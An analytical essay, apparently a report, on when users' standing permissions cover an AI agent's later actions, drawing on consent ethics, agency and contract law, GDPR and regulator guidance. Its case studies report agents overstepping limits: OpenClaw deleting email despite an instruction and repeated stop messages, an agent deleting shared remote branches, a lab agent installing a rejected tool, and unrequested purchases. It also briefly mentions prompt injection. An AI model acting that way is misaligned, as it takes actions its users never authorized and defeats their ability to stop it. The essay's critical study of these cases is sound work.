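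Some users want to be surprised. Dougherty imagines that Cameron agrees to let Taylor spring a surprise. Cameron doesn't know what is coming but has a rough idea of the sort of thing Taylor might do, and seems to have consented to anything of that sort. A punch would also be a surprise, but Cameron could fairly complain of never having agreed to one. The case is harder if Taylor does something harmless that Cameron had no idea was possible, such as stroking a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl. Dougherty considers the question finely balanced, but leans toward saying that people can't consent to what they can't conceive of. Dougherty adds that the act might still be permissible because Cameron wanted a new experience.

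Luo was curious about what OpenClaw could do, so he was partly asking to be surprised. If he had never heard of a dating site where agents flirt for their owners, he can hardly have had one in mind, even implicitly. It doesn't help much to say that he consented to a general kind of new experience, because this turned out not to be the kind he wanted.

### Choosing to let someone else decide

Biobanks, which store tissue samples and medical data for research, can't list a sample's later uses when the donor signs. UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people. Asking all of them again for every project would be expensive, and many would probably start agreeing without reading. Some biobanks therefore use broad consent. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes this from blanket consent, which allows unrestricted future uses. Broad consent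 is also given once, but with restrictions on things like governance, risk and review.

Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend broad consent by arguing that people often knowingly let others decide for them. Marriage is a commitment to an uncertain future, and someone at a restaurant can ask a friend to order for her. She needs to know how her friend will choose, and with what values and goals, but not which dish is coming. Similarly, a biobank donor consents to a system of governance under which others choose the projects. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* adds that the main risk to donors is the exposure of sensitive information. That risk depends mostly on how the biobank is run, so donors can learn about it before they sign.

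This is a good argument, and it makes the evidence that people don't read terms seem less important. A person can skip the terms and still know that she is handing over decisions. Sheehan and colleagues still require her to understand what broad consent is and how much is at stake, but the reading studies didn't measure that.

Critics reply that broad consent isn't specific or informed enough to be valid. Donors who hear nothing about particular projects may also be unable to choose in line with their own values. Defenders point to the safeguards around the choice, without which broad consent is hard to distinguish from blanket consent. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* found that people involved in Malaysian biobanking all said they used broad consent, but described something closer to blanket consent.

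The first safeguard is that the person understands what kind of decisions she is handing over. At the restaurant, she knows that she will get food and roughly what it will cost. A biobank donor knows that her sample will go to medical research. A user easily meets this condition with an agent that only books restaurants. If the agent has access to a mailbox, a browser and a bank card, she doesn't meet it unless she gives the agent a fairly definite job, because the decisions it could make have little in common.

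Sheehan and colleagues also think researchers should design the choices that donors get, because research is a shared project that needs expertise and stable participation. They contrast it with a pick-and-mix sandwich shop, where customers are the authority on their own lunch. This claim doesn't carry over well to a personal agent, which mostly deals with the user's own affairs and so is much more like the sandwich shop. Their argument can show that a user may hand over decisions to an agent, but not that the provider should settle which ones.

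The decider must also be trustworthy, and someone must supervise it. Sheehan and colleagues want an independent, open governing body that includes patient representatives and members of the public. *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank* describes a further safeguard, in which a research ethics committee approves every future project. O'Neill adds that people need simple ways to check that what happens is what they agreed to.

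Consumer agents are weakest here. The provider typically builds the agent, sets the default permissions and decides which actions need approval, and it usually benefits when people delegate more. These agents have no obvious equivalent of the ethics committee. Software can record every call an agent makes, which should make checking easier than at a biobank, but few people will read a log with hundreds of entries. O'Neill's warning about checking procedures that individuals can't feasibly use also applies to these logs.

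Finally, the person must be able to withdraw. Sheehan and colleagues allow the terms of withdrawal to be fixed in advance. A donor might be able to withdraw completely or only from future research, much as an airline passenger can change her mind at the gate but not once the plane is taxiing. Users of agents are better off than people whose data has been used to train a model, because removing that data's influence completely is nearly impossible (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*). Someone who properly disconnects her mailbox stops the agent from using it again, although, as with the old Claude Cowork session, it isn't always obvious that access has ended. But disconnecting won't bring back an email the agent has already sent. Broad consent is therefore easier to defend for sorting and drafting than for sending, paying or permanently deleting.

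### When wishes or circumstances change

Most everyday consent expires without anyone saying so, like Yusef's consent to a kiss, but digital permissions often last until someone removes them. According to *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a patient can withdraw consent at any time, and a change of circumstances can undermine it unless the patient has heard about the change and approved it.

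Suppose a woman tells her agent in March to accept every invitation from her running club. In May she injures her knee, and in June the agent enters her in a race. Taken literally, her instruction covers the race, but anyone who heard it would have assumed it applied only while she could run. On the communication account, this can be an unspoken condition of her original consent. Now suppose that her knee is fine but she has fallen out with the organizer and told nobody. If consent depends on what she intends, hers ended when she changed her mind, although the agent had no way to know, whereas if it depends on what she has communicated, it presumably lasts until she says something. The second view seems fairer, provided that withdrawing is easy, because nobody could rely on a standing permission that a private change of mind could end.

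The provider's side can change as well. Biobanks didn't foresee that sequencing the whole genome of every sample would become valuable, or that drug companies would invest in collections built with public money. Sheehan and colleagues would let the governing body ask donors for consent again in special circumstances, including changes in policy or in who can use the data. An agent that gains the ability to make payments has arguably changed more than a biobank does in those circumstances, and earlier permission to manage someone's shopping list shouldn't let it start buying things.

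Refusing also takes less understanding than agreeing. Dougherty gives the example of a patient too drunk to give valid consent to an anti-nausea drug. Medical staff might be allowed to give it to him for his own good if he asks, but it doesn't follow that they may force it on him if he refuses. A user who types "wait, stop" may have no idea what her agent is doing, and may be wrong to worry. The agent should still stop, unless stopping halfway would do more damage than finishing.

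It is less clear what an agent should do when a user has tried to restrict her own later choices. She might tell her agent in the morning to refuse any purchase she asks for after midnight, then ask it at 1 a.m. to buy a coat. She understood both instructions, and she may well regret whichever one the agent follows.

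## How does the law limit a general grant of authority?

American courts interpret a general grant of authority narrowly, even though they often hold people to terms they never read. A woman who clicks "I agree" can lose her right to sue in court because of a clause she never opened. But if she signs a power of attorney that lets her son do "all acts" she could do herself, in many states he still can't use it to give away her savings.

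Both rules can hold because courts apply them to different questions. In a contract dispute, courts mainly consider what the company could reasonably take the customer's click to mean, whereas in a dispute about an agent's authority, they consider what the agent could reasonably think the principal wanted. So a click may be good evidence that a contract exists but very poor evidence of what someone wanted done in her name.

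### When a click makes a contract

To enforce its online terms, a US company usually has to prove that its website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the customer did something, such as click a button, that unambiguously showed assent. It does not have to prove that the customer read them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule under California law in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), and *From Click to Contract* (Butler, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rule in recent decisions from the Second, Sixth and Seventh Circuits.

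Courts usually accept clickwrap as consent, because the box or button has no purpose except to signal agreement. Most recent disputes concern "sign-in wrap", where a line of text near an ordinary button such as "Continue" tells customers that they accept the terms by going ahead. JustAnswer's customers paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, and under the terms this enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The court found no contract, because some customers had seen only an inconspicuous notice, and others had seen a pre-ticked "I agree" box with nothing explaining that clicking "Connect now" would count as acceptance.

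The court also expects people to look harder for terms when a transaction suggests a continuing relationship, such as when they create an account, start a free trial or enter a card number. Setting up an AI agent usually involves at least one of these, so a provider that has users tick a clear box would probably have little trouble enforcing its terms.

The Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc*, an unpublished decision from August 2026, shows how much the formation of an online contract can depend on layout. Two customers bought home security equipment online and then signed up for a trial of the company's alarm monitoring. The purchase page created no contract because the notice was in small gray text some way below the "Place order" button and stood out less than a nearby warning about saved card details. The first two forms for the trial also created no contract. They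 seemed to be about consent to receive messages, and they stated that customers agreed "by submitting this number", but the button was labeled "Next".

Both sides accepted, however, that one of the customers, Travis Schlueter-Beckner, had entered a contract through a later form. Its terms incorporated a separate set of arbitration rules, which took several steps to reach and let the arbitrator decide which disputes belonged in arbitration. The court enforced the terms and sent all his claims to arbitration. That result is strange as a finding about what he agreed to, and makes more sense as a rule about when a company may rely on a click.

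Court rulings on whether users have accepted online terms are hard to predict. *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case in which a lower court found no contract because a dating site hadn't made users scroll through its terms. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the notice was conspicuous enough.

Snyder and Mirabito argue in *Boilerplate* that whether terms bind a customer depends in practice on whether the customer had an "opportunity to ignore" them before buying. They compare two Uber drivers who sued the company, neither of whom knew its terms. The terms bound the driver who had clicked the link himself. They didn't bind the other, who had given an Uber representative his user name and password, because she had clicked for him. The second case probably doesn't help a user whose AI agent accepts a website's terms before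 she has seen them. The representative worked for Uber, whereas the agent works for the user, and the American statute on electronic transactions favors treating the agent's click as the user's.

### Blanket assent

Courts have reasons other than consent for enforcing unread terms. Taylor (2011) explains in *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts* that a standard form saves a company the cost of bargaining with each customer, and the savings can lower prices. The Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in 1991, when it upheld a clause on a cruise ticket that fixed where passengers could sue.

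The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn also tried to find some consent in these contracts. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that a customer who signs a form specifically agrees only to the terms she bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. She also gives "blanket assent" to whatever else is on the form, as long as it isn't unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undercut the terms she bargained for. The limit of reasonableness is the main point of the theory, so the assent isn't really blanket despite its name.

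Section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law from 1981, sets a related limit. A standard term is not part of the agreement if the company had reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed if she had known about it. According to the official commentary, a company may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre, is oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. Courts have applied the rule fairly rarely, mostly to insurance policies. They can also strike down terms as unconscionable or contrary to public policy, but Snyder and Mirabito think that only the most outrageous terms are likely to fail on those grounds.

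Suppose a company sells an assistant that summarizes email, and its terms let the assistant sign contracts of any value for the user. The company has good reason to believe that most customers would refuse this clause if they noticed it, so the clause should fail under both Llewellyn's theory and section 211(3). A company that has received hundreds of complaints about the clause has even more reason to believe this. It makes sense for the rule to depend on what the company has reason to believe, because the provider usually knows much more than any user about how the agent surprises people.

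Margaret Jane Radin, in a 2013 book also called *Boilerplate*, objects that blanket assent isn't consent, because people can't agree to terms they don't know exist. Lawyers have gradually replaced real agreement with assent, then with notice, and finally with a mere chance to read, while claiming the moral authority of an agreement. Radin calls this "normative degradation". She also objects that companies can use standard forms to take away rights that a legislature has given to everyone.

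Radin seems right that this is a very thin kind of consent. Someone can knowingly let a friend order dinner for her, but the friend is on her side, while the company that writes a form is the other party to the deal. Llewellyn's limit of reasonableness may protect the customer from bad terms, but that protection comes mostly from a judge's view of which terms are reasonable, and very little from the customer's assent. So even if courts are right to enforce an agent's terms of service, their decisions are weak evidence that the user authorized any particular thing the agent did.

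### What a human agent may do

Agency law gives much more weight to what the principal wants. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct toward the agent designate or imply, and what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs, even if the words could cover more. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

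Suppose the owner of a small firm tells her bookkeeper to "deal with the office move". Hiring a removal van is implied, and giving the bank the new address is incidental. Signing a ten-year lease on a larger building is neither, although it is related to the move. If the bookkeeper knows from experience that the owner says "deal with" when she means "get me some quotes", he shouldn't hire the van either.

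Under the same test, the owner can't rely on a limit she never mentioned. The bookkeeper's authority depends roughly on what a sensible assistant would have taken the owner's words to mean. If the owner wanted to use her cousin's van but didn't say so, the bookkeeper still had authority to hire a van.

The rule would have helped Jason Yeh if his assistant had been human, since finding open dinner reservations doesn't require booking one. If Yeh had asked for a table at eight, he would have authorized the booking, and accepting an ordinary cancellation policy would probably have been incidental to it.

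Wide discretion doesn't remove these limits. According to the Restatement's commentary, a reasonable agent should assume that the principal has not authorized crimes or torts unless something specific indicates otherwise. The agent should assume the same about acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction she asked for, which is another reason the long lease is unauthorized.

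Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable to an outsider even when her agent had no actual authority, if her own conduct led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent could act for her. An owner who lets her bookkeeper call himself "director of property" may have to honor a lease he signs without authority, and may then have a claim against him. Her liability doesn't imply that she wanted the lease, because the doctrine protects the landlord's reasonable reliance.

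### Acts that general words don't cover

Some acts are risky enough that lawmakers won't let anyone infer permission for them from general wording. More than half of US states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006. If a principal grants authority to do everything she could do herself, her agent gets broad powers over matters such as property, banking, investments, taxes and lawsuits. But the agent needs an express grant to do any of the following:

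- create, change or end a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass shared property to the surviving owner
- create or change a beneficiary designation, for example on a life insurance policy
- delegate the authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to certain survivor benefits, including those under a retirement plan
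- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for other people and is allowed to delegate.

States can add an eighth item, the power to refuse property that would otherwise come to the principal. Even an express power to make gifts normally has a per-recipient limit tied to the annual federal gift tax exclusion. The statute's standard form lists the special powers in a separate section, with a warning that they could greatly reduce the principal's property or change who inherits it. The principal initials each power she wants to grant.

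Most of these acts can take something valuable from the principal without giving her anything in return, and several can benefit the agent. A father may still be glad for his daughter to make gifts on his behalf, but he has to put that permission in writing, which takes a minute while he is well. If he leaves it out and later develops dementia, his daughter may be unable to make a sensible gift that he would have approved.

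That drawback is much smaller with an AI agent, since its user can normally still answer questions. The argument for reading her general instructions narrowly is therefore stronger than for a power of attorney, at least if the agent doesn't have to ask her too often.

Deciding what should be on the list is harder. Lawyers have long experience of how people misuse powers of attorney, and the acts that can ruin an estate are fairly few. An AI agent can cause trouble in many more ways, some of which nobody has seen yet. Large purchases, permanent deletion and accepting legal terms are obvious candidates. Delegation is another, because an AI agent may pass part of its work to a second agent that the user never chose. Separate initials protect people only if they think about each one, and someone setting up an agent might click through eight boxes without doing so.

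### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

None of these limits on human agents applies directly to software, because agency in law is a relationship between persons. The principal and the agent agree that the agent will act for the principal and under her control, and this creates duties such as loyalty and care. A language model can't take on a legal duty, pay damages or be sued. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way she didn't expect.

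Current opinion in Europe is similar. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* rejects the idea that agents are or should be legal entities, even if organizations try to blame them for errors. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, argues that under European law consent always comes from a person.

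In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 governs many of the contracts that software makes. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* reports that 52 states and territories have enacted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step. This definition clearly includes AI agents, but it doesn't make them agents in the ordinary legal sense.

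Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the result. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 14 establishes only that such contracts can exist, and leaves their terms to ordinary contract law. Section 9 connects a contract to a person. Under that section, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

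This can leave the user of an AI agent with less protection than the principal of a human agent. If an employee ignores his instructions and buys a $900 coat, his employer can argue that he had no authority to buy it. But a tool has no authority to exceed, so if the AI agent is only a tool, the shop can argue that the user bought the coat herself.

That was a reasonable approach to the simple ordering programs of the 1990s. An office manager who set a program to reorder paper whenever stocks fell below ten boxes had, in effect, approved each order in advance. An AI agent has to interpret its instructions, so the user may not have approved anything like the purchase it makes. Courts could deal with this by borrowing the test of actual authority, or by holding that a purchase against clear instructions wasn't the user's act. Section 14 doesn't require either approach. The act's rules for correcting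 errors cover how to undo a transaction, not whether the user authorized it.

Rida's account of European law is more favorable to the user but has a gap. Rida calls the AI agent a technical means of expressing someone's will, which suggests a tool, but also says that its acts bind the user only within the authority she granted, subject to apparent authority. The rule about authority was made for human representatives, and it isn't obvious that it applies to a tool. Rida does suggest a practical way to prove authority, using the EU's planned digital identity wallet. The wallet could carry a certificate stating, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. A shop could check the certificate before accepting an order, and could then hardly claim to have been misled about the limit.

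Alternatively, the company behind the software could be the user's legal agent. Consumer Reports, which has considered developing its own agents, describes an arrangement in which the provider acts as an intermediary under its own identity, with permissions from the user. The provider could then owe her a duty to act reasonably and competently. This would solve much of the problem, because a court could again assess how someone with duties to her understood her instructions. A provider's terms might deny that it is her agent, but that wouldn't settle the matter, since courts look at how the parties actually deal with each other. It is still uncertain whether courts would treat a company as a user's agent when none of its staff has seen her instructions.

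The position is simpler when a business uses an AI agent to deal with its customers. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance doesn't cover a consumer whose own agent has bought the wrong thing.

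### Consent to the use of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a much higher standard for consent than American contract law does. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or another clear affirmative act. To be informed, she must at least know who will process her data and for what purposes. She should be able to accept some purposes and refuse others. A company must keep its request for consent separate from other matters, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

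Consent must be specific mainly because the same data can serve different purposes. Someone may be happy for a company to use her location to show her a map but not to choose advertisements for her. A single "I agree" doesn't separate the two, so the company can bundle a service people want with uses of their data they would otherwise refuse.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019 partly for this kind of bundling. People setting up an Android phone could create a Google account by ticking boxes to accept the terms of service and the processing of their information described in the privacy policy. Their acceptance covered all of Google's purposes at once, including personalized advertising and speech recognition. Google had put the setting for personalized advertising behind a "More options" button and ticked it in advance. The CNIL found the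 consent to personalized advertising invalid because it was neither specific nor unambiguous, and because Google had scattered the relevant information across several documents. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. A conspicuous box that users had to tick might well have been enough to form a contract in California.

The GDPR's standard for consent applies to the processing of personal data, not to everything an AI agent does. If a woman validly consents to a company's use of her email for drafting replies, she has allowed that use of her data. Her consent does not settle whether the agent may resign from her job, even though the agent would have to process her data to write the letter. A contract to buy a coat does not depend on GDPR consent either.

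Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for processing data. A company can rely, for example, on the need to perform a contract with the user or on a legitimate interest that her rights don't override. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for organizations from Spain's data protection regulator, describes an employer that replaces its travel administrator with an AI agent. The employer needs no new legal ground if the agent consults the same services and processes the same data, but it does need a ground for any extra processing. The AEPD adds that using an AI agent is not a purpose in itself, so an employer presumably can't justify collecting more data just because the agent works better with it.

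The ICO similarly warns that organizations may define purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent could do, and it tells them not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Health data and other sensitive categories need extra justification, such as explicit consent. The ICO thinks explicit consent may be difficult to obtain for AI agents unless people have a real choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data.

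### What regulators have said about agents

Much of the official material on AI agents is still preliminary. *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the ICO's January report as the first on the subject from a data protection regulator, but notes that it isn't formal guidance. In October the ICO followed it with a 37-page call for evidence, which sets out how the regulator currently reads the law on matters such as transparency and purpose (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document isn't binding, although the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's Richard Nevinson was firmer on the general principle, saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

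Some of the regulators' limits apply regardless of what the user agreed to. The AEPD's guide recommends a security rule of thumb it calls the "Rule of 2". An agent should not do all three of these things without supervision: read unchecked outside material, have access to sensitive information, and act automatically. An agent that answers email by itself can easily do all three, which the AEPD would not allow. The main danger is prompt injection through a stranger's message, which the user's permission does not prevent.

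On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced a firmer limit. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several large technology companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages that people's agents could reach. The commission told them this would not comply with the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it. One of its concerns was that the people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists.

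In October, Spain's regulator also urged users not to give AI agents permanent authorizations and to set "clear limits", according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). It recommended reviewing an agent's memory and history as well. This is advice, so ignoring it doesn't by itself invalidate a permanent authorization. Users who follow it still have to work out which later actions a more limited authorization covers.

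## When does a standing authorization cover a later action?

Philosophers of consent and American agency lawyers have mostly worked on delegation separately, but they set similar limits on it. Together these limits suggest five conditions. A standing authorization covers an AI agent's later action if:

- the user understood what kind of action she was permitting
- the action serves the purpose she gave, in a way she would expect
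- its cost, its reach and the difficulty of undoing it fall within what she could foresee
- circumstances have not changed in a way that matters to her permission
- she can find out what the agent did and can withdraw her permission.

The set is a synthesis, not an existing legal test, and it borrows rules for human agents that don't directly bind software.

### Where the conditions come from

The requirement that people understand the kind of action they are authorizing comes from Millum and Bromwich, who think people must know what they are consenting to, and from Sheehan and colleagues, who let people hand over decisions if they know roughly which ones. Agency law has a similar rule for conflicts of interest. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal only if she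 consents to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also disclose the material facts. An owner can therefore let her bookkeeper take a commission on the furniture he orders for her, but telling him to do whatever he likes wouldn't cover a secret commission.

The condition about purpose combines Manson and O'Neill's idea that people waive rights for a particular purpose with the Restatement's rule that authority extends to "necessary or incidental" acts. Courts have applied this rule to relatives and others who sign papers when someone enters a nursing home. Lexplug's *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* summarizes a Nebraska case in which Frank had authority to sign the papers needed for Manda's admission. The court held that his authority didn't extend to an optional arbitration agreement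 that waived her right to go to court. The Arkansas Court of Appeals (2024) drew the same distinction and added that a party can't evade it by describing the agent's role more abstractly. This is useful for AI agents too, because a description as vague as "helping with the trip" could cover almost any act.

The main philosophical source for the condition about cost, reach and irreversibility is Dougherty's view that people must understand the major risks. The legal sources are the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which requires an express grant of authority for the most dangerous acts, and the Restatement's commentary on acts that have significant legal consequences of their own.

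The condition about circumstances comes from section 3.09 of the Restatement, under which an agent's authority ends when something happens from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Section 2.01 also concerns what the agent reasonably believes when he acts, not what he believed when he got the instruction. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the same authorization may carry different weight from one day to the next, even for an apparently identical task.

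The last condition has its philosophical sources in biobank safeguards and O'Neill's call for simple ways to check. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can, with few exceptions, revoke an agent's authority despite any agreement between them, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* adds that a principal can give new instructions along the way. Withdrawal is harder when software passes work on. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a second AI agent may carry on as if the user still consented, and that companies may already have stored her data.

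Some users seem to care about much the same things. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterward what happened.

### Which conditions can trade off

Three of the conditions are always necessary. The user must have understood the kind of action, the action must serve her purpose, and circumstances must not have changed materially. If any of these conditions fails, the agent has done something she didn't permit, even if the action costs little or can be undone. An agent that spends 50 cents on something unrelated to its task has exceeded its authorization, though few people would complain.

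She must also keep some power to withdraw, because without it she has given up control of the agent. How soon she needs to hear about each action depends on the stakes. A weekly summary is enough if the agent sorts newsletters, since she can move them back. If it transfers money, a notice afterward may come too late, so her original permission has to be more specific, for example by naming the recipient and the maximum amount. In general, a vague permission can cover actions that are low-stakes, visible and easy to undo, while actions with severe or irreversible effects need a specific one.

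Millum and Bromwich would probably reject the condition about foreseeable harm, but it seems safer to keep it until software companies clearly owe their users something like a doctor's duty of care.

### Five cases

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission designs on a scripted day in which an agent helps its user prepare for a trip. The user wants a ride to the airport, and the agent books one at 6 a.m. for $35. The booking meets all five conditions, provided she can see it and cancel it. She may still want the agent to ask before it spends money, which Yan treats as separate from whether the task requires the action. If she has said so, the agent has to ask, because that limit is part of what she permitted.

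The same agent also buys a $25 airport lounge pass that she didn't request. Her instruction doesn't cover the pass because she can catch her flight without it. Like the optional arbitration agreement in the nursing home, the pass is related to the task but not needed for it. The price and the kind of action aren't the problem, since the pass costs less than the ride and is also a travel purchase. If she had told the agent to make the trip as comfortable as it could for under $100, her instruction would have covered the pass.

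It is less clear whether Jack Luo authorized the dating profile that OpenClaw made for him. He knew OpenClaw would open accounts for him, but a profile that offers him to strangers as a potential date goes well beyond the work of an assistant. He also had little reason to foresee who would see the profile. He could presumably delete it, which limits the harm but doesn't mean he asked for it. His instruction to join other platforms probably didn't cover the profile. OpenClaw takes instructions by chat message, so it could have asked him in a few seconds.

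In one case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent chose a plausible kind of action but went too far with it. Programmers keep separate versions of their code in branches, which can be local (on one person's computer) or remote (on a server that colleagues often share). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Deleting branches is a normal way to clean them up, so the action fits both the request and its purpose. But the user may have meant only local branches, and she had no reason to expect that the cleanup could remove her colleagues' work.

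Anthropic would block the command for similar reasons, since the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. A colleague who still has a copy of a remote branch can sometimes restore it, but the agent had no reason to count on that. If the user had asked the agent to delete three of her own remote branches by name, her permission would have been specific enough.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more, and her instruction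 was lost. She sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue's instruction clearly did not cover the deletions. She had allowed suggestions but expressly ruled out deleting anything. A human assistant wouldn't gain authority by forgetting such an instruction, because his beliefs about what she wants must be reasonable given what she has told him. She then withdrew any remaining permission in her messages. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", which seems a little hard on herself. She set a clear limit, tested it and objected within minutes, but the software neither kept to the limit nor stopped.

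An agent can also wrongly treat a refusal as out of date. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university lab that decided against installing a software tool. The lab's main agent, which had recommended the tool, acknowledged the decision. Six hours later the lab's lead researcher shared an article about the tool for discussion and then wrote "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool with his approval, started without waiting for an answer, and added 107 unauthorized components. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that ambiguous remarks can't authorize consequential actions, and that software should enforce earlier refusals instead of leaving them as messages for the agent to remember.

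### The delegation envelope

Before acting, an agent has to decide whether the action is authorized, often without knowing exactly what the user meant. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, April 2026) proposes making this decision with a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that a person or an organization authorizes in advance. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it abstains or refers the matter to someone with authority.

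A standing authorization covers a later action only if the action fits what the person asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. In one example, a company's agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks first if the increase is close to that cap, and it can't change an international itinerary without approval.

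Since the agent often has to estimate whether an action meets the requirements, Armesto and Kolb also give a version that uses probabilities. The agent may act if:

Pr(all four requirements hold, given what the agent knows) ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action and α(R) is the confidence needed to go ahead, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb don't give values for α. A simple way to choose them is to compare the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a question takes up c dollars' worth of the user's time, an unauthorized action costs her H dollars, and the agent is authorized with probability p. Acting without asking is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × H is less than c, so the threshold for p is 1 − c/H.

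Now suppose the agent is 98% sure that each requirement holds, and that the four judgments are independent. Its overall confidence is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92%. If a question costs $1 of the user's time, the results are:

- An unwanted draft email would cost her $5, so the threshold is 80% and the agent writes it.
- An unwanted hold on a fare would cost her $10, so the threshold is 90% and the agent places it.
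- An unwanted nonrefundable ticket would cost her $200, so the threshold is 99.5% and the agent asks.

The agent would have to be almost 99.9% sure that each of the four requirements is met to buy the ticket without asking. These judgments are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably misjudge its authority too.

A more serious problem is that the probability may be the agent's own estimate. After compaction, OpenClaw may have assigned a high probability to Yue wanting her email deleted, and a high threshold doesn't help if that estimate is wrong. A fixed cap that ordinary software enforces, such as the $200 limit on fares, avoids this problem, at least for anything with a price.

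Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are each authorized on their own can be unauthorized in combination. A user's permission for purchases under $50 doesn't cover forty of them in an afternoon. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. By "authorized" they mean only that an action follows the stated policy, so a very broad set of permissions that the user never understood would still be blanket consent.

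### Whether the conditions make delegation pointless

An agent that checked all five conditions with its user before every step would be useless. Jenkins and colleagues expect requests for explicit consent to every decision to fail because people would stop paying attention, as they have with cookie banners.

But a user doesn't have to foresee each step. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair her brakes. She doesn't need to expressly authorize him to turn a half-inch socket counterclockwise, and her request plainly doesn't authorize him to open a research lab for new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts is somewhere in between, and is presumably incidental to the repair.

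Incidental acts can even include accepting legal terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The court held the homeowners to the terms printed on the packages, including an arbitration clause. Courts ruled differently in the nursing home cases, largely because the arbitration agreement there was optional. By analogy, an AI agent asked to buy shingles could accept terms that come with every pack, but shouldn't tick a box for an optional extra.

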